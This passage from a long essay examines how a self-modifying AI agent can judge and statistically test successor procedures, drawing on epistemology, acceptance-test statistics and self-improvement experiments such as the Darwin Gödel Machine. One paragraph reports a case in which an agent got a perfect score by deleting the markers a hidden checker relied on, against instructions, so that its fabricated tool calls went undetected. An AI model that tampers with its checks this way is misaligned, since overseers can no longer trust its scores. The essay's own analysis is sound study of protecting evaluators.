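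With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. A larger λ makes the agent slower to learn. Lewis found that, by one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given sample. If the agent has seen nothing, or only things of one kind, that value is 0. The method with λ = 0 becomes certain after a single observation, so an agent that saw slow traffic on one rainy day would be sure of slow traffic on the next. Lewis thought adopting this method would be unreasonable, and preferred to blame the measure of accuracy.

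His formula also shows how an agent could drift. With no observations, in a universe of N things, the method with parameter λ recommends the one with parameter

λ(N − 1) / (N + λ).

If N is 1,000, the method with λ = 2 recommends λ = 1.994. An agent that followed such recommendations 1,000 times without observing anything would end up with λ at about 0.32, and would then jump to conclusions much faster. Spielman argued that Lewis set up his equations wrongly and that all the admissible methods in the family are immodest, as the example of 0.7 and 0.8 would suggest. If that is right, the drift disappears, but immodesty no longer helps to choose among these methods. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Lewis continued to treat immodesty as a condition of stable trust.

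Some procedures stop being immodest when the agent gets certain evidence. A conciliatory procedure moves an agent's opinion towards the opinions of trusted advisers who have the same evidence and disagree. Elga points out that it can give incoherent advice when the disagreement is about how to respond to disagreement. Christensen illustrates this in *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021) with a philosopher called Connie. She learns that most experts reject her internalism, and conciliates by becoming less confident in it. She then learns that most experts also reject conciliation, because they hold that a rational person thinks for herself. If she conciliates about that too, the change she has just made is irrational according to her new theory of rationality.

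Elga proposes conciliating about many matters but not about disagreement. Christensen thinks Connie can accept the tension. The experts' theory concerns intellectual independence rather than accuracy, so she can regard her revised opinion as irrational and still expect it to be accurate. This defence would fail if the experts had told her that conciliating makes people less accurate. An agent that chooses procedures in order to have true beliefs would then need something like Elga's exception. Without it, following its conciliatory procedure would lead it to stop conciliating.

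### When a rival looks better from the inside

The rival that reported 0.8 had nothing to teach the agent, which already knew both the evidence and the rival's answer. Matters are different when the agent can't predict what Q will report. Suppose Q reads a road sensor that P can't read, and the agent knows that Q's forecasts are right 95% of the time, whether they are for slow traffic or clear roads. Q reports a credence of 0.95 in slow traffic when the sensor suggests it, and 0.05 otherwise. Its expected loss is

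0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475,

compared with 0.21 for P. P itself now favours the switch.

Here disagreement counts in Q's favour. The improvement of 0.1625 equals the average squared distance between P's 0.7 and the credences Q might report, whereas in the earlier example Q looked worse by the squared distance, 0.01. The difference depends on how the agent would respond to Q's answer. An agent that would move to 0.95 on hearing "0.95" should expect the disagreement to make it more accurate, but one that would stay at 0.7 on hearing "0.8" should expect Q to be less accurate. The gain is an instance of the value of information. An agent that obeys the laws of probability, and will update by them, never expects free evidence to make its credences less accurate.

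Q can also be better informed because it computes more. Suppose someone asks whether an eight-digit number is prime. P estimates a probability from how common primes of that size are, while Q tests the number. Both start from the same data, but P can still favour Q because P hasn't worked out the answer those data imply. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would have no use for Q, because it would already know every consequence of its evidence. Real programs don't, so extra computation may be one of the most common good reasons for an upgrade.

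*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) calls an adviser a guru when one defers completely to her judgment. Roughly, this means believing what one expects she would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence. A person's future self can be a guru even if it has forgotten something, because the person defers to what that self would believe with the lost information restored. An agent can treat a successor procedure the same way. Suppose the transport program has a note that a bridge will close tomorrow, and the rewrite would delete that note. P can defer to the forecast Q would make with the note, but Q's 95% record may be a poor guide to how accurate Q will be without it.

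An agent can thus endorse a successor that sees or computes more, but not one that merely weighs the same evidence differently. A successor's good track record is itself new evidence, so it is not an exception. Suppose the agent learns that traffic was slow on 80% of the days when P's forecast was 0.7 and Q's was 0.8. If P can take this record into account, its own credence on such days will rise to 0.8 and the disagreement will disappear. If P can't adjust its forecasts, the agent may have to install Q to benefit from the record. Even then, the agent needs some way to generalize from the record, and an anti-inductor would treat the same record as a reason to avoid Q.

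### Arguments that use the rule they defend

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. "Induction has worked, so it will go on working" is rule-circular, and so is any defence of P that relies on P alone.

Such an argument is a test because a rule can fail it. Induction fails in the contrary world, and crystal-gazing fails if the ball shows the answer "No". But many bad rules pass, including anti-induction with a terrible record. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior gave a still simpler example with an invented connective, "tonk". One rule lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and another lets us infer B from "A tonk B". Together they let us infer any conclusion from any premise, including that the tonk rules never lead from truth to falsehood.

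In a 2000 essay on our knowledge of logic, the philosopher Paul Boghossian defended rule-circular arguments only for rules that help to fix the meaning of a real concept. One such rule is modus ponens, which goes from "A" and "if A then B" to B. Someone who refused ever to use it would arguably not understand "if", so a thinker may use it without defending it first. The tonk rules don't qualify, because "tonk" has no coherent meaning. This is a reasonable way to exclude tonk, but it does little to help an agent choose between inductive procedures, because the inductor and the anti-inductor can both understand "rain" and "tomorrow".

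David Enoch and Joshua Schechter proposed a different restriction in 2008. They held that a thinker may rely on a basic method if it is indispensable to a project that rationality requires, such as explaining the world around us. A method is indispensable if it is possible to succeed in the project by using it, and impossible to succeed if it doesn't work. Crystal-gazing isn't indispensable, because science could explain the world even if crystal balls were useless. Some form of induction probably is. But if P and Q are two workable forms of induction, the agent could still succeed with one if the other failed, so neither is indispensable and the test doesn't rank them.

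It is also unclear whether an agent can ever revise its most basic rule in response to evidence, a question the philosopher Hartry Field raised in a 2000 paper on a priori knowledge. If the rule specifies when to switch methods, the agent is still following it after the switch. For example, an agent that switches to Q under the rule "Use P until Q has the better record, then use Q" hasn't revised that rule. If the rule doesn't specify a switch, the agent seems to have no reason to make one. Field held that calling a rule reasonable evaluates it and doesn't report a further fact about it. On this view, people can evaluate a rule by how well they expect it to serve them, although they still use their present rules to form that expectation.

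For a program, much of this puzzle depends on what counts as P. If P includes the code that compares reasoners and installs new ones, swapping the reasoner leaves that code, the most basic part of P, unchanged. But a self-modifying agent can also overwrite the comparison code. It may have used its old rule to approve that change, but it won't use that rule to judge the next one.

### The adoption problem

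An agent may accept that a rule is good and still be unable to use it. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in lectures in the 1970s, and Romina Padró developed it in her 2015 dissertation under the name "the adoption problem". Someone who has never gone from a general statement to one of its instances would draw no conclusion when told that all ravens are black and that a certain bird is a raven. If a teacher explained that every general statement implies each of its instances, he could believe her and still be stuck, because her principle is itself a general statement. To apply it to the statement about ravens, he would have to go from the principle to one of its instances, which is the kind of step he can't take.

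Kripke and Padró concluded that nobody can adopt the most basic rules of logic, such as modus ponens. Someone who already reasons by such a rule has no need to adopt it, and someone who doesn't cannot start doing so just by accepting it. Yudkowsky likewise suspects that no argument could persuade a listener who lacks modus ponens. But people who can already apply general statements can adopt many new rules, such as a recipe for long division.

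Kripke and Padró were writing about people, so applying their argument to a program that edits its own code goes beyond what they claimed. Editing seems to avoid the problem in one respect. Suppose the transport program stores its principle for combining two defaults as a sentence but has no code that applies it, so it doesn't combine them. If the program adds a few lines of code that carry out this step, it will start to combine defaults, whether or not it has ever accepted the sentence. Adoption in Padró's sense means coming to reason by a rule because one accepts it. Installing code is more like brain surgery, which could also give someone a new habit of inference without persuading them of anything.

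The problem returns when the agent has to decide whether to install the code. The amended switching rule, to replace P with Q whenever the agent should expect a gain, is itself general and conditional. A program that stored this rule as a sentence but couldn't apply general or conditional statements could never act on it. Some part of the agent must already carry out the step from "the expected gain is positive" to installing Q. An agent without the most basic rules could acquire them by accident or from an engineer, but it couldn't choose them for good reasons.

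### Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

So far the agent has used P to judge Q without any special reason to doubt P. Christensen considers a case where such a reason appears. Amelia is flying an unpressurized plane and correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She then notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where she knows the risk of hypoxia is high. Hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment without making people feel impaired. She could reason that she has enough fuel according to the formula, that her calculation gave the same answer, and that hypoxia therefore hasn't affected her calculation. Christensen thinks this would be plainly irrational because it relies on the reasoning she has grounds to doubt. He holds that she should assess her reliability independently of that reasoning.

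A program can follow this advice if the evidence of a fault concerns only part of it. If a log contains evidence that the transport program miscounts rainy days, the program shouldn't use its counts to check its counts, but it could compare its past forecasts with readings from a road sensor. If the evidence concerns everything P does, no independent part remains. Christensen thinks rationality requires people to respect specific evidence that some of their thinking is unreliable, but not to justify all their thinking from outside it.

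Respecting such evidence can break the laws of probability. In another of Christensen's examples, Amelia is confident of two claims about people's birthdays, correctly deduces a third, and then remembers that the altitude may be impairing her reasoning. She should lose confidence in the third claim, but not in the first two. Suppose her credence that the first two are both true is 0.95, and her credence in the third falls to 0.6. Since the first two together imply the third, the third must be at least as probable as their conjunction. A credence of 0.775 in both the conjunction and the third claim would give her a better total Brier score whatever the truth is, but she can use this fact only if she trusts her deduction. So an agent that sensibly doubts itself may not be immodest, and may still be unable to tell which rival would do better.

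*I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) points out that an agent should respond differently to evidence that P is usually wrong than to evidence that it is merely unreliable. Suppose P answers yes-or-no questions about trains, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. If P is right half the time, its answers are worthless, and the agent should move to a credence of 0.5. If P is right only 10% of the time, its answers are very informative, because the agent can be right 90% of the time by reversing them.

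An agent that judges its beliefs by those same beliefs will find it hard to go on believing that it is an anti-expert, someone whose beliefs on a subject tend to be false. Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think they are, and the Brier score gives a simple limit of this kind. An agent with credence p expects a loss of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, the loss from always saying 0.5. So an agent that obeys the laws of probability can't expect its present credences to do worse than that, even if they are doing much worse.

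In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) takes Egan and Elga to hold that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. He disagrees about real people and thinks such a belief can be an improvement for them. This seems right for self-modifying programs too. A program might store the note "my train forecasts are usually wrong" while its old code goes on producing them. The note and the forecasts conflict, but the program is better off with the note because it gives the program a reason to rewrite the code.

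Reversing one's answers doesn't always work. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses a case that goes back to Conee, in which a neurologist wears a device that makes its wearer believe her brain is in a certain state exactly when it is not. If she believes that her brain is in that state, she is wrong. If she doesn't, then it is in that state, and she can work this out, but once she does, she believes it and is wrong. Conee recommended suspending judgment. Sorensen objected that she would then be refusing an obvious inference, and argued that no evidence could make it rational for her to believe that the device works. Raleigh replies that a thinker can get into a similar position without any device, just by considering the thought that she is not in the total state of mind she is in now.

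A program can face a similar problem if someone asks it, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. If it declines to answer, "no" is correct, but the program can't say so without making it false. Installing Q doesn't help, because the question is then about Q's answer. Questions like this limit every procedure that has to answer questions about its own answers, so they give an agent no reason to prefer one procedure to another.

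### Small errors in choosing a successor

An agent that can rewrite itself repeatedly may also get worse through a series of choices that each look acceptable. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the ability to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges its successors by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much worse an agent can become if it is slightly less than perfectly rational.

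In their model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts and also chooses its policy (the rule that selects its actions) for the next step. It earns between 0 and 1 unit of value per step, and it discounts the future, so that value one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. The most it can earn in total is therefore 1/(1 − γ). The agent doesn't optimize perfectly, but at the start its expected total is within ε of the best possible. The theorem is that by step t, the policy then in use can be expected to earn less from that point on than the original policy would, by as much as

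min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss grows exponentially because of the discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent with a small tolerance now can accept a much larger loss later. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum total of 10. The possible loss is 0.74 by step 20 and the full 10 by step 45. Tětek and colleagues construct an example that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, the agent chooses a slightly different successor each time, acts perfectly for 44 steps, and earns nothing after that. Discounted to the start, the loss is only 0.097, which is within the agent's tolerance.

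By contrast, if an agent optimizes perfectly but has somewhat inaccurate beliefs, goals or discounting, its possible loss doesn't grow over time. With γ at 0.9, an agent with a 1% error in its beliefs about what will happen next can lose up to about 1.65 of the 10, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Such an agent never picks a successor it judges worse than its present policy. Immodesty gives similar protection and has the same drawback, because the agent judges successors by its mistaken beliefs, and one without those mistakes looks no better to it.

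The theorem describes a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change its policy to almost anything at any step, that these changes have no direct effect on the world or the agent's goals, that the agent runs forever, and that no human operator steps in to correct it. They recognize that an agent whose discounting reflects what it really values has lost almost nothing by its initial standard. The decline matters if designers added the discounting only to make planning easier and care about the distant future.

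The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves also needs care. A fixed program with a timer could act well for 44 steps and then stop, and it would be equally close to the best possible total at the start. Requiring the agent to be within ε of the best in every situation it reaches, not just at the start, prevents this. A self-modifying agent that met the same requirement at every step could never fall more than ε behind. To get that guarantee, it would have to check each new policy when that policy takes over, because the first policy's good performance doesn't ensure that its successors will perform well.

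## Testing a candidate against a record of answers

P's rating of Q mostly measures how far the two agree. An agent can learn more by running both on questions whose answers it already has and counting how often each is right. The transport program, for example, could run both on last year's questions and compare their answers with what the road sensors recorded. A good result can justify a switch, even to a procedure that P would have rated as worse. But in some cases even a perfect record is no evidence that a procedure is reliable.

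### A gauge checked against its own readings

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable although she has no reason to think so. She has no other way to check her fuel level. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she infers that the reading is correct. After doing the same with each day's reading for ten days, she believes that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten, and concludes that it is reliable. This reasoning is called bootstrapping, and it would give a broken gauge the same perfect record. Stewart Cohen raised a closely related worry in 2002 under the name "easy knowledge".

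Most philosophers agree that Roxanne's conclusion is unjustified, but they disagree about where she goes wrong. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) argues that she makes her mistake on the first day. He holds that people are justified in trusting a source only if they already have justification for believing it is reliable. Roxanne has none, so she was not justified in believing the tank was full, and everything she infers from that belief is unjustified too. On this view, asking a questionable source about its own reliability is no worse than asking it about anything else. Barnett gives the example of Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and believes him when he says yes. A knave would also have said yes, but Raymond had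 no reason to trust the stranger on any other subject either.

Other philosophers would let Roxanne trust the gauge on the first day and object only when she concludes on the tenth that it is reliable. Barnett argues that this position is hard to maintain. If the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", the reading must be correct, and ten correct readings out of ten are good evidence of reliability. Anyone who lets her believe these premises has to say what attitude she should take to the conclusion. Suspending judgment seems unreasonable if she believes the gauge has made no errors in ten days.

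An agent choosing a procedure doesn't need to settle this dispute about where the fault in Roxanne's reasoning lies. Her method gives every gauge a score of 100%, so she can't use the score to tell a good gauge from a bad one.

### Where the answers come from

An agent can make the same mistake less obviously by using P's answers as the answer key. Suppose that P is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and Q on 90%, and that their errors are independent. P then scores 100% and Q scores 74%, because Q agrees with P when both are right (72% of questions) and when both are wrong (2%). Q looks far worse than P even though it is more reliable. If the agent used Q's answers as the key instead, Q would score 100% and P would score 74%.

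The key doesn't have to be perfect. If a road sensor is wrong on 5% of questions, and its errors have nothing to do with those of P or Q, a procedure with reliability r will agree with the sensor on a share of

0.95 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.9 × r.

P then gets 77% and Q gets 86%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right and the gap has shrunk only from 10 points to 9.

The order can change if a candidate shares the sensor's errors. Suppose Q learned about traffic from this sensor's old readings, and is wrong wherever the sensor is wrong and on another 5% of questions. Q is right 90% of the time, but it agrees with the sensor on 95% of questions. A rival that is right 93% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with the sensor on only about 89%. An agent that trusted these scores would prefer Q by a wide margin, even though the rival is more reliable. The answers should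 therefore come from a source whose errors are independent of the errors of every procedure being tested.

The agent also needs a reason to trust the source, as Barnett's principle implies, and it still has to use P to assess that reason. But the agent may be able to use P to tell whether a sensor usually detects stationary cars, even if P is unreliable for judging whether Q reasons better.

### How many questions a test needs

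Even with a perfect key, a procedure can do well by luck. The best way to limit the effect of luck is to give P and Q the same questions, so that an easy set helps both. For each question, subtract P's score from Q's. If scores run from 0 to 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that the average difference over n random questions exceeds the true difference by t or more:

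chance ≤ exp(−n × t² / 2).

To keep this chance at or below α, the agent needs

n = 2 × ln(1/α) / t².

For a margin of 0.02 and 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and n is about 23,000. If an agent switches only when Q leads P by more than two percentage points on 23,000 questions, it has at most a 1% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than P.

This protects the agent against bad candidates but may also exclude good ones. If Q's true advantage is exactly two points, its measured lead will exceed two points only about half the time. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of questions that guarantees a good chance of passing. At the same confidence, a candidate with a two-point advantage needs about 67,000 questions to have a 90% chance of passing.

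Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every difference is −1 or 1. If P and Q are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, most differences are 0 and the average varies much less. By the usual normal approximation, a two-point lead is then convincing at the 99% level after only about 1,350 questions.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) leaves out the questions on which P and Q do equally well and treats the others as a series of bets. The agent starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which grows by half each time Q is right and P is wrong, and halves each time the reverse happens. The agent accepts Q if the stake reaches 20. If Q is no better than P, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough, because 1.5^8 is about 25.6. The agent can check the stake after every question and stop as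 soon as the result is clear. It can't do that with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a number of questions fixed in advance.

### Why the winner's score is too high

These calculations cover only one candidate. Suppose an agent tests 20 candidates on the same 100 questions, and each is right 80% of the time, like P. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. It would seem seven points better than P but would only have been luckier on those questions. With 1,000 questions, the best score would still be about 82% on average. On new questions, the winner would average 80%.

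A self-modifying agent that keeps any change that raises its score runs this kind of contest continually. ZayxShawn compares such an agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one set of data and believes whichever ones look significant. In the experiments, small language models answered questions while another model suggested edits to their instructions. On school mathematics, the usual rule of keeping whatever scored higher tested edits on the same 40 problems in every round. Across the experiments where no large improvement was available, this rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on a separate set of problems. The most fragile model ended up 4.9 points worse. The betting test accepted almost nothing. In other runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, and the betting test accepted its removal and no other edit.

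### Dividing an error budget

A 5% limit on each decision still lets errors build up, since an agent that tests 100 useless candidates could expect to accept as many as five. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If this overall limit is B, the agent can allow test number k an error chance of

B / [k × (k + 1)].

The first test gets half the budget B, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the total never exceeds B however many tests follow. A failed test uses up its share too. With B at 5%, the error limit is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.05% for the tenth. For a margin of 0.02, the first test then needs about 18,400 questions by the Hoeffding formula, the tenth about 38,500 and the hundredth about 61,000.

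This safety causes the agent to miss improvements. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent with such a budget will accept only finitely many changes in its lifetime if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit. In their simulations with made-up improvements, separate 5% tests led to at least one false acceptance in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs. The shared budget reduced this to 0.20% or less, but the agents ended up with lower scores. Nearly all the errors it prevented were harmless because the changes had no effect.

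Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a method called TRUST with a looser standard. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower the agent's performance by a given amount or more. In their experiments, the limit is 30% and the amount is 10 points. By default, TRUST divides the 30% equally over 30 rounds, which gives each round 1%. The error limit for a test is this 1% multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, so it is 1% at first, 2% after one acceptance and 3% after two. It can rise because one bad change is a smaller share of a longer list. A language model can raise or lower a round's allocation after looking at the candidate, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgment is wrong.

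Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other acceptance rules on three benchmarks, covering reading and programming, with two language models. They applied each rule using 200 validation problems and measured its results on 300 others. These are the averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Largest fall along the way (points) |
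|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever scores higher | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE's betting test | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues' budget with Hoeffding's inequality | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

Only three changes passed the test based on Hoeffding's inequality across all the runs, because 200 questions are far too few for that test. Even if the agent used a whole 5% error allowance on one test, a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 17 points to pass.

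Keeping whatever scores higher worked surprisingly well. Nearly half the changes this rule accepted were not improvements, yet it finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average and beat it in two of the six combinations. Bad changes do less damage when the agent keeps making good ones too. That makes the rule more acceptable for an agent that can tolerate temporary setbacks, but not for one that might be in charge of something important when it is performing at its worst. TRUST's results were also much better than its formal guarantee, which would allow 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by 10 points or more. The guarantee also relies on a correction for reusing validation problems, and Gao and colleagues don't yet know how to calculate the right size of that correction from data.

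### Gains on failures and losses elsewhere

Agents often look for changes by studying their failures, so a change may fix those but break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculate how much improvement on failed tasks is enough to make up for what the change breaks. They study agents that rewrite their own harness, the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model.

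Each task earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the current agent fails a share Z of tasks. If it fails a certain task on some runs and solves it on others, that task counts partly as failed and partly as solved. Let λ be the least that a candidate must gain on the failed tasks, averaged over all tasks. Let δ be the most by which its reward may change on the solved tasks, on average and in either direction. The candidate's overall improvement is then at least

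λ − (1 − Z) × δ.

The candidate is certain to be an improvement if λ is greater than (1 − Z)δ. Here λ is its gain on the tasks the agent fails, averaged over all tasks, Z is the share of tasks the agent fails, and δ is the largest permitted change in reward per solved task. If the agent fails 300 of 1,000 tasks and δ is 0.05, then Z is 0.3 and λ must be more than 0.035. The candidate could lose at most 35 units of reward on the 700 solved tasks, so it has to gain more than 35 on the other 300, or about 0.12 per failed task.

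The agent can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues propose a "two-gate" rule. The estimated gain on failed tasks must reach a threshold τ, and the estimated change on solved tasks must not exceed δ. The agent sets τ high enough to cover errors in its estimates. If e1, e2 and e3 are the largest likely errors in the gain, the failure rate and the change on solved tasks, the guaranteed improvement is

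τ − e1 − (1 − Z + e2) × (δ + e3),

where Z is now the estimated failure rate, and the rule requires this guarantee to be positive. If each error is at most 0.01, τ has to exceed 0.0526 instead of 0.035. A threshold of 0.06 would then guarantee an improvement of about 0.007.

These guarantees add up over successive changes. If the chances of a misleading estimate at each step total no more than 5%, the final agent is better than the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed improvements, with at least 95% probability. This holds even though each agent influences which changes come next. But the agent must collect new reference data after each accepted change, because the old data describe its predecessor's failures.

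The rule also can't approve any change once the agent performs well enough. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and the agent fails 4% of tasks. Repairing every failure would gain 0.04, but with δ at 0.05, the permitted change on solved tasks could lose 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, so the rule would reject even a perfect candidate. With the same scoring and δ, it stops approving changes once the failure rate falls below about 4.8%, or about 6.7% if the combined measurement error is 0.02.

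An agent can get past this ceiling by measuring how much each candidate loses on solved tasks, instead of assuming the worst loss that δ permits. Cai and colleagues prove that an agent using this rule can accept improvements that it would have to refuse under the two-gate rule. They also prove a lower bound on the worst-case expected number of test runs under any rule. This bound doubles each time the gap between the agent's performance and a perfect score halves.

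Cai and colleagues tried a related validation rule on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three ways of generating changes produced 288 outputs. On separate audit problems, about a third of these appeared to gain at least 0.05 on failed tasks while changing by no more than 0.50 on solved ones. Only two of the 288 passed validation, which used 48 tasks for each of four contexts. For one rejected candidate, further runs supported a real gain of at least 0.0556 on the audit problems, so the agent missed at least one good change because it had too little evidence. But the audit target was too loose to show that a third of the outputs were improvements, because under their condition a gain of 0.05 offsets the permitted change of 0.50 only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

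The theory also assumes that the reward measures an output's true value. If the two can differ by up to 0.004, a guaranteed reward improvement of 0.007 does not guarantee any improvement in true value, because the reward could be 0.004 too high for the candidate and 0.004 too low for the current agent. The reward must stay the same throughout, and the test tasks must be representative of the tasks the agent will face. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average. With δ at 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of the solved tasks could go from complete success to complete failure. If those were the questions about bridge closures, the agent might have good reason to refuse a change that passed both gates.

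### Systems that test their own rewrites

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code and tests the results on programming benchmarks. The system is partly named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead of a proof.

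The system began with one coding agent, which had a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analysed its own test logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The simple switching rule would instead discard any version less reliable than the current one. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

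To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested each SWE-bench agent on 10 tasks and gave another 50 to those that passed. They expanded the test to 200 tasks only for agents that solved more than 40% of the first 60 and were among the best two in the archive. The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so part of the winner's 38.0% was probably luck.

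The improvement was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although its developers hadn't used Polyglot to select it. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, but that gain is small enough that it might be chance. The SWE-bench agent also kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues switched both agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

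In another experiment, the system raised its score without getting better at the task. The language model sometimes wrote out a fictitious tool call, complete with invented results, instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this. Their code added special markers to the record of each real tool call, and a hidden checking function looked for those markers in the model's own text. Finding them there would show that the model had imitated a call. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers from its logs, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker could no longer detect invented calls. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking functions.

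The cheating agent shows that independent errors are not enough if a candidate can alter the evidence about itself. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data and the error budget in a protected layer that candidates can't change. An agent in such a system can still rewrite its reasoning, but changing the test requires a separate argument, because passing the old test is not evidence that the new one is good.

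Wu and colleagues demonstrated the whole procedure on an image classifier. In the first round, the system trained three continuations of the classifier at different learning rates and picked the one that did best on development images. It then compared that version with the old one on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system installed the new version. The second round's winner gained 0.43 points on the development images. On fresh draws, it was right and the installed version wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system kept the installed version. On a further set of images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better. Two decisions are too few to show how often the method errs. When they revised their paper, Wu and colleagues also stopped counting some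 earlier results as certified, including reported successes on a simulated moon-landing task, because the published bounds did not support them.

Later systems have changed what the agent tests and what it can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. An agent with an ordinary score may be worth keeping if it tends to produce good descendants, much as a less accurate P can be worth keeping if it leads to better data. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit how it modifies itself. The original could not change how it chose parents or maintained its archive.

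### When an agent can do without its teacher

All these tests rely on an outside source of right answers, which may be expensive or only temporarily available. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks when an agent can stop consulting such a source and still be certain of answering every future question correctly. Lu assumes the source is never wrong.

In one of his examples, a rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The agent knows this but doesn't know that the digits added are the last two. It asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and hears 0, 1 and 1. It still can't dismiss the teacher, because a rule that uses only the third digit from the end would give the same three answers. The two rules disagree about the number 1. Asking about 6 added no information, since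 the answers for 3 and 5 already determined the answer for 6. If the agent had asked about 1 instead, the three answers would have identified the rule, and it could have answered correctly about every number from then on.

The same approach works for any finite list of candidate programs if the agent has a set of questions such that any two of the programs that agree on the whole set agree on every question. The agent asks a question from the set that the remaining programs answer differently, discards the programs that answered wrongly, and repeats until those left all agree. With N programs on the list, it needs at most N − 1 answers.

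Lu proves that no general procedure can find a suitable set of questions from the programs' code, even for a list of two programs. If P and Q have agreed on the first million inputs, they may agree on all the rest or differ on the next one, and a search for a difference will never end if there isn't one. A procedure that always found a suitable set could be used to solve the halting problem, and no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The agent could still succeed in particular cases. It could prove what it needs about the three-digit rules in a few lines, and if it knew that two programs differed somewhere, it could find the difference by searching.

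Most agents can accept a small error rate, and they can often dismiss the teacher sooner. Lu simulated learners whose questions came mostly from a familiar part of the range, with only 1% drawn from the whole range. A rule that dismissed the teacher when fresh tests showed an error rate of at most 2% did so in 91% of trials, and the average error afterwards was about 0.3%. A rule that waited until the incoming questions had settled every possible answer dismissed the teacher in only 5% of trials, because informative questions were rare. A learner that could choose its questions from a known suitable set always finished, after 8 to 16 answers. When 10% of questions came from the whole range, a learner that only waited for its predictions to stop changing dismissed the teacher with an error rate above 2% in about a third of trials.

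A learner that has settled the answer to every question stays correct even if the mix of questions changes. If it has only passed a test at 2%, that result holds only for the test's mix of questions, and the learner might need its teacher again if rare questions became common.

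## Replacing a procedure or overruling it case by case

An agent with room for both P and Q could keep both, using P by default and letting Q overrule it in particular cases, as a doctor might follow a diagnostic formula but depart from it for an unusual patient. To decide when Q should overrule P, the agent needs to know more than which procedure is more reliable overall.

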